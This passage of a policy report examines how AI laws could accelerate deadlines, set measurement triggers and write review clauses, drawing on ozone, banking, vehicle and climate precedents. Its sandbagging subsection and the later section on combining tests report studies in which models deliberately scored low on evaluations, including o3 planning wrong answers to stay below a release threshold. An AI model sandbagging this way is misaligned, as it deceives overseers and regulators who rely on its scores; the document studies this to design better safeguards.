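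On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other agencies said the same day that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies will finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

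None of these announcements changed a binding date. The NSA's release was advice and set no new deadline. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), but did so voluntarily.

There are good reasons not to turn the advice into an immediate order. Officials see no immediate threat to the public, and some devices have cryptography built into hardware that their owners would have to replace. If the deadline came before the replacements were available, it could disrupt the systems it was meant to protect. But some of the harm from waiting can't be undone. As the NSA warns, adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later, and a later upgrade won't protect what they have copied. Setting no date for banks, hospitals and power companies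 is therefore harder to defend than leaving the 2030 dates unchanged.

Two of the grounds in a law like section 606 would have applied to this case, because new evidence pointed to a greater danger and a substitute was ready. But the petition procedure would have worked badly, because an outside petitioner could not have shown adequate data. The companies and the government haven't named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know are sworn to secrecy. Even well-informed outsiders could misread the situation. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, but Anthropic later said the two were unrelated.

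The regulator's deadlines would also have been too long. If someone had filed a petition on 5 December 2026, the regulator could have waited until June 2027 to answer and until June 2028 to issue a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch about a year before that.

### What an AI law would need to copy

An AI law could keep the structure of section 606 but change the grounds and shorten the time limits. The entries in the right-hand column are suggestions, and their numbers are judgments.

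| Element | Section 606 | An AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds, any one of which is enough | New science on harm; available substitutes; a faster treaty schedule | Evidence that a dangerous capability has arrived or will arrive before the duty starts; companies can comply sooner; an international agreement sets an earlier date |
| Who may petition | Anyone who can show adequate data | Anyone, with a confidential route for company staff and researchers |
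| Time to answer | 180 days | 30 days |
| Time to issue the rule | 1 year | 90 days |
| Minimum notice to companies | None stated | 60 days, or longer for duties that need new equipment |

This would take six months from petition to binding duty, instead of 18 months plus whatever notice EPA chose to give. Six months is still long for a fast-moving danger. A legislature could let the regulator impose a light duty, such as incident reporting, by temporary rule and take public comments afterwards. Doing the same for licensing would be riskier, because a mistake could keep a useful product off the market.

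How much evidence a petitioner must provide should depend on who has access to it. Anyone with the right instruments could measure ozone, but the company that tests an unreleased model holds the results. A petitioner should therefore need only a credible reason to investigate, such as a leaked test result or a public model that performs unexpectedly well. The regulator should then be able to demand the full results. This is another reason to start incident reporting and whistleblower protection early, since a regulator that receives no information from companies has little basis for a decision.

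Drafters also need to decide what happens if the regulator doesn't answer a petition to bring a date forward. For an information duty that is cheap to comply with, the statute could treat silence as approval. For an expensive duty, this could let a weak petition succeed because the regulator was short of staff, so it is safer to let the petitioner ask a court for a quick order requiring the regulator to decide.

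Companies may petition for selfish reasons. A large developer that already pays for outside audits could ask for an early start to burden a smaller rival. Regulators needn't refuse a petition for that reason, since CFC producers also stood to gain from the rule they supported and the ozone layer still benefited. But they have reason to check whether the smaller companies that the duty covers could comply by the new date, and to give them longer if they couldn't.

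### Making the power survive in court

A company facing an earlier deadline has a strong incentive to sue, and US courts now give regulators less leeway than they used to. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A general instruction to "protect the public from AI risks" probably wouldn't support an order to start licensing two years early. Section 606 is much safer from legal challenge because Congress explicitly told EPA to replace the dates in the law with stricter ones.

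The wording also has to cover dangers that the drafters didn't foresee. EPA learned this when it used another section of the ozone law to make companies give up hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but don't deplete ozone. In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down part of the rule, holding that EPA could require companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals but could not require those that had already switched to HFCs to switch again. Congress had to pass a new law in 2020. An AI law that let the regulator act only on evidence about biological weapons would have the same gap if the first dangerous ability were hacking.

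The regulator can also give independent grounds for the new date. If it explains why each would justify the date by itself, the rule can survive even if a judge rejects one of them.

A power to bring dates forward on the basis of a treaty needs support in national law. In 2006 the same appeals court refused to enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on the details of methyl bromide exemptions, because those decisions were not US law. An AI law that relies on dates from an international body should therefore name the body and require the national regulator to issue a matching rule.

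EU legislators can let the Commission change only the non-essential parts of a law. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add high-risk uses, but not bring application dates forward. To allow this, legislators would have to specify which dates the Commission may move and how early each can be.

### Whether AI has anything like a substitute chemical

The most serious objection to copying ozone law is that other chemicals could replace CFCs in refrigerators and foam, but an AI model's useful ability may be the same as its dangerous one. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps companies repair them and criminals exploit them, so a developer can't always replace it with a harmless model that does the same job.

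This objection is strong against bringing forward a ban or a licensing duty. Methyl bromide is probably the better guide for these. If users have no good alternative and foreign rivals can carry on, a regulator that moves the date forward should expect demands for exemptions and pressure on the legislature to reverse the decision. Drafters could plan for this by allowing limited release to approved users, such as companies repairing their own software, while the general restriction applies. Binding competitors is also harder than it was for CFCs, because customers can download a foreign model without it passing through customs as a tank of refrigerant must.

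The objection is much weaker for reporting, security and audits, which don't require a company to give up its product. For these duties, companies need only a practical way to comply, and they often have one before the law requires it. If several developers already hire outside auditors, for example, a regulator has good evidence that an audit duty could start sooner. A company that already pays for audits may even welcome an earlier date, for the same reason that CFC producers did.

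There can also be substitutes for whatever the AI threatens. In the cryptography case, NIST's new algorithms can replace the encryption that the models' findings weaken, although nobody has proposed replacing the models themselves. A legislature could therefore let regulators bring forward the duties of AI developers and also the duties of banks, hospitals and power companies to protect themselves. The second power would be useful even if the dangerous model belonged to a foreign company beyond the regulator's reach.

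## Choosing measurements that start a duty automatically

A regulator with the power to bring a date forward may hesitate to use it while companies dispute the evidence. A legislature can avoid this delay by writing a measurement into the law, so that a duty starts once a model's test score, or the computation used to train it, passes a stated level. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable limit on scaling up would also need a trustworthy measurement. US bank supervisors have worked under automatic triggers since the early 1990s, and their experience shows how a trigger can fail even when everyone applies it correctly.

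### Capital bands that oblige supervisors to act

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that bank supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. GAO recommended a "tripwire" system that would force them to act. The same year, Congress created *prompt corrective action*, which sorts banks into five bands by their capital and requires supervisors to do more as a bank falls to lower bands. The table simplifies the levels in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

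| Band | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Supervisors can restrict deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisors can also have directors and managers dismissed |
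| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | – | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the law's first serious test. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest bands, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering those bands. The law was supposed to protect the deposit insurance fund, but all 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, only slightly less than the 29.1% for the other 25.

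These figures may understate the benefit, because a bank that stayed healthy to avoid the lower bands doesn't appear among the failures. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason. The rule also helped state supervisors close failing banks when others were pressing them to wait.

The main weakness was that a bank's capital falls late, only after borrowers miss payments on bad loans and the bank records the losses. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at healthy ones. A GAO model combined several such indicators. Using data from early 2008, it estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without setting off the trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

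Supervisors often already knew about the trouble. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than 80% had been on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for about 21 months. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the bank failed. GAO recommended that supervisors consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. Supervisors raised the capital levels for the bands in 2013, but by June 2015 they had not added any other trigger.

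### Why Silicon Valley Bank's capital gave no warning

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with capital ratios well above the minimum for the top band. At the end of 2022, its holding company had common equity equal to 12% of risk-weighted assets, above the average for banks of its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, reports that unrealised losses on the bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion during 2022. The bank's capital ratio excluded these losses, although they exceeded the holding company's common equity of $13.7 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and they asked for another $100 billion the next day.

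The bank did cross other thresholds, but the duties they triggered would have started too late. It passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, which made it subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, but because of transition periods its first test would have come in 2024. In December 2022 it also passed a threshold for short-term funding that would have required it to meet a minimum liquidity ratio from the fourth quarter of 2023. Even that would have changed little, since the Federal Reserve applied a reduced version of the ratio to banks of this size, and Silicon Valley Bank already met it. Under the full version, the bank's ratio in December 2022 would have been 91%, below the required 100%.

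Supervisors could act without a trigger. The bank had three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group, but the Federal Reserve's procedures did not specify how many would justify enforcement. Staff began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

Federal Reserve officials told GAO that stricter criteria could limit examiners' ability to respond to new risks. FDIC officials added that the next crisis might not have the same warning signs as past ones. These are good objections to relying on fixed triggers alone, but they are weaker against a law that sets a minimum response to known warning signs and leaves supervisors free to do more.

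### A buffer that supervisors can raise and release

Basel III also has a trigger that responds to the whole economy. When lending booms, supervisors can make banks hold a *countercyclical capital buffer*, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, on top of their other requirements. The guide for setting it is the gap between a country's total private credit, as a share of GDP, and the long-run trend of that share. The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is two percentage points or less, and 2.5% when it is ten points or more. Between those levels the buffer rises in a straight line, so a gap of six points gives 1.25%.

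Supervisors must take account of the guide but may depart from it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) calls this "guided discretion". Supervisors give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a reduction takes effect immediately because the buffer is meant to keep banks lending in bad times. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero at once and cancelled a rise to 2% due that December.

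Discretion is useful because the guide can mislead. When GDP falls in a recession, credit rises as a share of it, so following the guide can raise the buffer just when banks need a lower one. But discretion also lets supervisors do nothing, and by the end of 2025, US regulators had never set the buffer above zero.

Duties for a dangerous AI model should start quickly and end slowly, which is nearly the opposite of the buffer's timing. With a year's notice, a duty could start after the period when it would do the most good, and lifting it quickly makes little sense while people still have copies of the model. The default should also be different. Under the buffer, banks face no new requirement unless a supervisor acts. An AI law could instead start the duty when the measurement crosses the threshold, and give the regulator 14 days to stop it by publishing reasons. For a duty that takes little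 work, such as incident reporting, the regulator would not need the power to stop it.

Mehta proposes an AI version of the buffer that would tighten requirements when leading models improve unusually fast. Mehta reports no experiments and acknowledges that AI lacks much of what makes bank ratios useful. Nobody can audit a model's abilities as an accountant audits a balance sheet, no market continuously prices a laboratory's risk, and no central bank can step in if the safeguards fail. A precise number could therefore give false assurance, as Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio did.

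### Four things an AI law could measure

Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking when a quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies these questions to the main candidates. Its entries on gaming are judgments.

| Measurement | When it is first available | How a company could game it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training, as an estimate | Copy the outputs of a larger model, or spend the computation when the model is used instead | The developer; data centre operators can check |
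| Capability tests | During or after training | Test half-heartedly, or train the model on the wrong version of the task | The developer and outside testers, if they get access |
| Revenue or users | After release | Move sales to another company, or delay release | Accountants for revenue; often only the developer for users |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Fail to report them | The developer, users and victims |

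Training computation gives the earliest warning. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and the developer may learn this before training ends. California's threshold of 10^26 operations includes computation used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

A computation threshold weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they need only a third as much each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and soon afterwards it would fall below the EU's threshold as well as California's. Computation also doesn't capture how a company distributes its model or how people use it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it works best as an easily applied first filter for models that deserve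 closer examination.

Revenue is easier to audit but has little to do with danger. SB 53 applies its heavier duties to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a company that passes that figure in March doesn't count as large until the following January. A small company with an exceptionally capable model might never reach it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with influential models, and advise against thresholds based on general company size. A revenue threshold is still useful for sparing small companies paperwork, as long as it doesn't decide who must secure a dangerous model.

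Incidents are the closest equivalent to bank capital, because they usually become visible after the damage has begun. Using them as a trigger also gives companies a reason to hide them. Reporting can be poor even without that incentive, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. It is safer to let an incident start an investigation, and to keep automatic duties for measurements that companies can less easily suppress.

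This leaves capability tests as the best main trigger for most frontier duties, since they measure something close to the danger itself. But Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. A law triggered only by the developer's own danger level would let each company choose when its duties start. New York City's law on automated hiring tools similarly left employers to decide whether they were covered, and few published the required audits.

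### How the AI Act combines a number with judgment

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start automatically when training uses more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below that threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

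The Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider besides computation, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can therefore respond to a small model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking, or to a moderately capable one that thousands of companies depend on.

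The Commission can also change the threshold or add new benchmarks. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to these changes, so designating one model can be quicker than changing the threshold for all models. In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure.

The weakness of the EU's approach is that a dangerous model below the threshold stays outside the strict duties until the Commission decides to designate it. US bank supervisors had similar discretion before 2008 and often didn't use it. Legislators could add a second automatic trigger, so that a stated score on an approved test of hacking or biological weapons ability would have the same effect as passing 10^25 operations. This would give developers more reason to game the tests.

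### When models do badly on purpose

A company that wants a low score can test its model poorly, for example by giving it too little time, leaving out useful tools or asking each question only once. Banks have had a similar opportunity, because Basel III let them use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, and lower estimates meant lower capital requirements. The Basel rules limit this with a floor. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives $50 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers should likewise publish their own figures alongside figures from a standard method, so that outsiders can see any gap.

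An AI model may also lower its own score on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Bank supervisors never faced this problem. Mehta cites two studies from 2024. In one, Van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on other tests. In the other, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that it would lose its arithmetic ability if it scored high. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, although nobody had told it to do badly.

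A 2025 experiment resembled a legal threshold even more closely. OpenAI and Apollo Research placed the model o3 in a scenario where scoring above 50% in chemistry would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some answers wrong to stay below 50%.

The researchers built these scenarios to look for such behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary testing. They do show that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can pretend to lack the ability to break into a computer more easily than it can fake having it. A law should therefore let one well-documented high score start a duty, but require more evidence before treating a low score as proof of safety. For example, testers could fine-tune the model to do its best, or examine its internal workings for signs that it is holding back. Both require much more access than an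 ordinary customer gets.

Drafters also have to decide whether to publish the threshold. Mehta prefers thresholds that move, arguing that a fixed one encourages companies to stop just short of it. But a moving threshold can create uncertainty, and a company that can't tell when a duty will start can't prepare for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which groups stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. The comparison is loose, because those players were unsure about nature rather than about a rule. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threshold, update it on announced dates and keep the test questions secret.

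### The event that starts the duty

Besides setting a threshold, the law needs to say when in a model's life the duty begins. Many rules use release, since that is when a product reaches the public. But suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model in January, lets its staff and their AI agents use it for eight months, and releases it in September. A duty tied to release would not apply during those eight months, even though someone could steal the model or it could damage the company's own systems.

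Mehta points out that companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. A reporting duty that began at release would not have covered the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, because both companies were still testing the models.

Existing laws only partly cover models used internally. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models attach mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. Its preamble indicates that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside them if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, but it also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

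A law can attach different duties to different events, depending on what people know by then.

| Event | What the regulator can know | Duties that could start |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans a training run above the compute threshold | The size of the run, but not the model's abilities | Registration, basic model security |
| The model passes a capability threshold | The test results | Strong model security, a confidential report, outside tests |
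| Staff beyond the testing team begin to use the model | How the company uses it and what limits it has set | Monitoring, incident reporting, an audit of internal safeguards |
| The company releases the model | Who will have access | A public safety report, permission to release |

The best objection to earlier events is that developers produce many experimental versions, most of which nobody uses for long. Fully testing each one would slow research and give the regulator more results than it could review. A drafter can limit the burden by requiring tests only when training computation has doubled since the last full test, and before anyone outside the testing team uses the model. Small experiments would then need no paperwork, but a model could not run a company's systems for months without being tested.

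### How far below the danger level to set the trigger

If a duty starts only when a model reaches the dangerous level of capability, companies begin preparing when they should already be complying. The trigger has to be below that level by at least as much as models will improve while companies prepare.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If companies need six months to comply, the trigger must be at least

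14 × 6/12 = 7 points

below the danger level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous at 180. The trigger then belongs at 173 or lower.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows why seven points isn't enough. In November 2026 it scored 174, which was above the trend and beat the previous record of 169 by five points. A gain that size usually takes more than four months. With the trigger at 173, the record would have jumped from four points below the trigger to one point above it. Companies need six months, but the remaining six points would have given them only about five at the trend rate.

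A margin of five points would put the trigger at 168, so the earlier record of 169 would already have started the lead time, with 11 points, or about nine months, still to go. But no fixed margin can protect against every acceleration. If progress then doubled to 28 points a year, those 11 points would take less than five months, and the duty would still start more than a month late.

The start-date rule can help choose the margin. Suppose forecasters expect seven points of progress in six months, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three points. If starting the duty a month late is as bad as starting it a month early, no margin is needed. If a month late is nine times as bad, keeping the chance that the danger arrives before the duty to 10% requires a margin of about 3.8 points, which puts the trigger near 169. Each additional point starts the duty about 26 days earlier,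 so too large a margin imposes the duty needlessly early.

The lead time must also include measurement time. If outside testers need two months to confirm a score, the trigger has to cover eight months instead of six, or 9.3 points before any margin is added. The lead time should also include every transition period, as Silicon Valley Bank's missing stress test shows.

A general index is only a rough guide to danger, since a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at hacking. The regulator can apply the same arithmetic to a hacking test, unless the test has a maximum score and the best models are already close to it. Scores then rise slowly however fast the models improve, so the regulator needs a harder test before it can set a sensible trigger.

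### Combining two tests

Any trigger will sometimes impose a duty on a harmless model (a false alarm) or fail to cover a dangerous one (a miss). Mengesha notes that false alarms also damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while misses let harm build up unnoticed.

Suppose a regulator has two tests whose errors are independent, and each catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If a flag from either test starts the duty, the rule misses a dangerous model only when both tests miss it. That happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the rule catches 96% of dangerous models. Both tests clear a harmless model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the rule wrongly flags 19% of harmless models. If the duty starts only when both tests flag a model, the rule catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless ones.

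The table shows what this means for 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either test | 96 | 4 | 171 | 36% |
| One test alone | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| Both tests | 64 | 36 | 9 | 88% |

Accepting a flag from either test, instead of requiring both, prevents 32 misses but adds 162 false alarms. It is therefore the better rule if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, a miss would have to be about 56 times as bad. Legislators who expect dangerous models to be rare need either better tests or a duty that does little damage when it applies to a harmless model.

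A flag from either test could start incident reporting and stronger security, but licensing could require flags from both, because false alarms are more serious there. Requiring both would miss more than a third of dangerous models, so a single flag should also delay release for, say, 30 days while another team tests the model again.

Sandbagging could make both tests miss the same dangerous models. Suppose 15% of dangerous models recognise both tests and hide their abilities, while each test still catches 80% of dangerous models overall. Accepting a flag from either test then catches about 85%, instead of the 96% expected if the tests' mistakes were independent, and the second test adds five percentage points instead of 16. Two sets of questions from the same laboratory would probably share this weakness. A regulator would gain more by pairing an ordinary test with a different kind of evidence,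 such as results from a fine-tuned version of the model or records of what the model has done inside the company.

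## Writing review clauses that can tighten as well as loosen

A threshold that suits this year's AI models may be wrong for next year's, and some dangers prove smaller than expected. Legislators usually provide for corrections with a review clause, but many clauses contain little more than a date and an instruction to write a report. A drafter has five choices to make:

1. When the review happens: at fixed intervals, after a particular event, or both.
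2. Who runs it: the regulator, an independent body or the legislature.
3. What evidence counts, and how much of it a change requires.
4. Which direction the review may move the duty: tighter, looser or either.
5. What happens if the review is late or nobody acts on it.

### California's electric car quotas

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the largest carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which then meant battery-electric cars. These had to make up 2% of each company's California sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Because the technology was immature, the board told its staff to report on progress at least every two years.

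For the 1995 review, the board hired four battery experts, who visited manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Japan. The California Air Resources Board's *Resolution 96-12* (1996) summarises their findings. Simple batteries would be ready for 1998, but carmakers believed the cars' short range would keep sales below the quotas. Better batteries could reach the market in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong. In March 1996 the board removed the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% quota for 2003.

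In return, seven carmakers agreed to sell cleaner conventional cars nationwide from 2001, three years before federal law could require it. They also promised to put up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads by the end of 2000, according to a state report copied by Tech Insider. A company that broke its agreement would owe damages, and the board could reimpose the quotas on it.

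The evidence supported having smaller quotas better than having no quotas. In its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*, the board disclosed that the carmakers had said they could build more than 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998. It estimated the 5% quota for 2001 at 50,000 cars, which implies about 20,000 for the first quota of 2%, so the carmakers could have built about 70% of that first quota. The board replied to critics that nobody knew whether enough people would buy the cars, and that a failed launch could set electric cars back by far more than five years.

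Later events support the board's doubts about batteries. *Driving Emissions to Zero* (Dixon, Porche and Kulick, 2002) found that battery cars were still a very expensive way to cut pollution. By then the board had halved the 2003 requirement for fully electric cars, to 2% of sales (WardsAuto, *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers*, 2001). In April 2003 it moved the start to 2005 and let hybrids meet part of the requirement (Automotive Fleet, *CARB Revises Zero-Emission Vehicle Program*, 2003).

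Still, battery developers unanimously told the experts that the rule had sped up investment. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, report that US patents related to electric vehicles were falling by about one a year before 1991, then rose by an average of 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. They caution that government and company efforts in Japan and France make it hard to isolate the rule's effect. Bedsworth and Taylor (2007), in *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program*, credit the rule with helping to bring thousands of extremely clean cars to California's roads, though in a very different way than its creators intended. But the Public Policy Institute of California, which published their study, warns that the repeated changes to the rule gave businesses uncertain signals and may have slowed innovation.

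California's reviews had a regular schedule and, in 1995, good outside evidence, but they had no way to restore a quota if batteries improved faster than expected. The board could have suspended the 2001 quota and stated the battery range and price at which it would return.

### Car standards that two administrations judged differently

In 2012 EPA set greenhouse gas limits for US cars up to model year 2025. Because the last four model years were so far ahead, EPA committed itself to reviewing their limits by 1 April 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vehicle Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2018), EPA proposed on 30 November 2016 to keep those limits and confirmed them on 12 January 2017, more than a year before the deadline and eight days before President Trump took office.

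In April 2018 the agency's new leadership withdrew that decision and found that the limits might be too strict. EPA's *Mid-Term Evaluation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Model Year 2022-2025* (2018) cites changed fuel price forecasts, weak sales of electrified cars, and the fact that many companies had begun to rely on saved-up credits to comply. The use of credits was new evidence, but the companies were still complying. The notice also criticizes the earlier EPA for allowing less than 30 days, over the holidays, for comments on its proposal, and that criticism has some merit.

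Both decisions drew on the same list of factors, including technology, cost, safety and the effect on the car industry. The factors were unweighted, and EPA did not have to show that anything had changed significantly. The outcome of a review under such a loose test can easily depend on the views of whoever is in office.

Opponents could also immediately challenge a decision to keep the limits in court, whereas a finding that the limits were inappropriate only started work on new ones. A federal court therefore dismissed a challenge to the 2018 finding, according to Justia's *California v. EPA* (2019). Public Citizen, one of the challengers, notes that the court said EPA would still have to justify any change to the limits. This gave the existing limits some protection, since they stayed in force until EPA replaced them in April 2020. But carmakers were already designing their 2022 models,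 and for two years they had reason to expect weaker limits.

### Overdue air quality reviews

The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national limits on six common air pollutants at least every five years, and to revise them if appropriate. EPA's *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* shows that 14 years passed between the 1979 and 1993 decisions, and almost 11 between those of 1997 and 2008. When EPA (2020) decided to keep its ozone limit, it said this was only the second ozone review it had finished within five years. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, examined more than 1,000 deadlines under the Act and found that EPA had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

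EPA's reviews can move a limit in either direction. In 1979 EPA raised the ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the older limit covered a wider group of pollutants (Legal Planet, *Evolving Air Quality Standards*, 2023). EPA has since tightened the limit three times.

Anyone can sue EPA for missing a review deadline, and environmental groups often have. By April 2026, reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), including the carbon monoxide review, which EPA last completed in 2011. Nobody had sued to force them, because environmental groups expected to dislike the results. A deadline that depends on lawsuits works only while someone willing to sue wants the review.

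EPA can revise its pollution limits early when the science changes. In February 2024 it lowered its limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, about three years after deciding to keep the old limit. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) reports that a court upheld the new limit in June 2026 and confirmed EPA's power to make such early revisions. The court also refused the Trump administration's request to cancel the limit without making a new rule, according to the programme's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. But the law firm Bracewell (2026) suggests that the ruling may also make it easier for EPA to reconsider limits it thinks are too strict.

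### When the UK may change a carbon budget

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to limit the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over each five-year period. The government sets each limit, called a *carbon budget*, about 12 years before the period begins. Ministers can later alter a budget only if significant changes have affected the basis for the original decision. They must first get advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body, and Parliament must approve the alteration.

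This test helped protect a budget from being loosened. When the government set the 2023–2027 budget in 2011, it promised a review in 2014, partly because some ministers feared that British industry would face stricter limits than its European competitors. The committee advised in December 2013 that circumstances had not changed enough to justify altering the budget, and in July 2014 the government kept it.

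A similar test for the Act's 2050 target allowed ministers to tighten it quickly. In October 2018 the UN's climate panel published a report on warming of 1.5°C, and the government asked the committee for advice a week later. In May 2019 the committee recommended raising the 2050 target from an 80% cut in net emissions to net zero. The stricter target became law on 27 June 2019, less than nine months after the UN report. But ministers left the budgets for 2023–2032 unchanged, although earlier governments had set them with the weaker target in mind. A target for 2050 also costs companies little in the year it becomes law, so ministers would probably find it harder to tighten a duty that binds immediately.

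An AI law could copy the requirement for a significant change and independent advice, but it would need much shorter intervals, since legislators can't sensibly fix limits for AI models 12 years ahead.

### Reviews in AI law

The table compares the main review clauses in the AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act details come from the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, and the SB 53 details come from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

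| | AI Act: yearly check | AI Act: full review | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Every year | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | By 1 January 2027, then every year |
| Who | European Commission | European Commission | California Department of Technology |
| Subject | Prohibited practices and high-risk uses | The whole Act | Definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" |
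| Direction | Either | Either | Either |
| If late or ignored | No automatic consequence | No automatic consequence | No automatic consequence |

The AI Act's yearly check does not cover the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission must evaluate the powers of its AI Office by August 2028, but the first scheduled review of the duties themselves is the one due in 2029. If a new danger from frontier models appeared in January 2027, that report could be 31 months away. The Commission can propose an amendment sooner, and Article 112 requires it to do so if necessary, considering technological developments and effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. But without a deadline, the Commission can more easily put off deciding whether an amendment is necessary.

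The Act makes some rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Under a 2026 amendment, the Commission can also limit duties for AI in some products that other EU laws already regulate, again only if overall protection does not fall.

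California's review is narrower because it covers who must comply but not what they must do. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, whether the definitions are simple, and whether outsiders can check them. These criteria are sensible. Because the department can recommend new definitions, it could propose changing the compute threshold's value or replacing the threshold altogether. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that laws allow for both.

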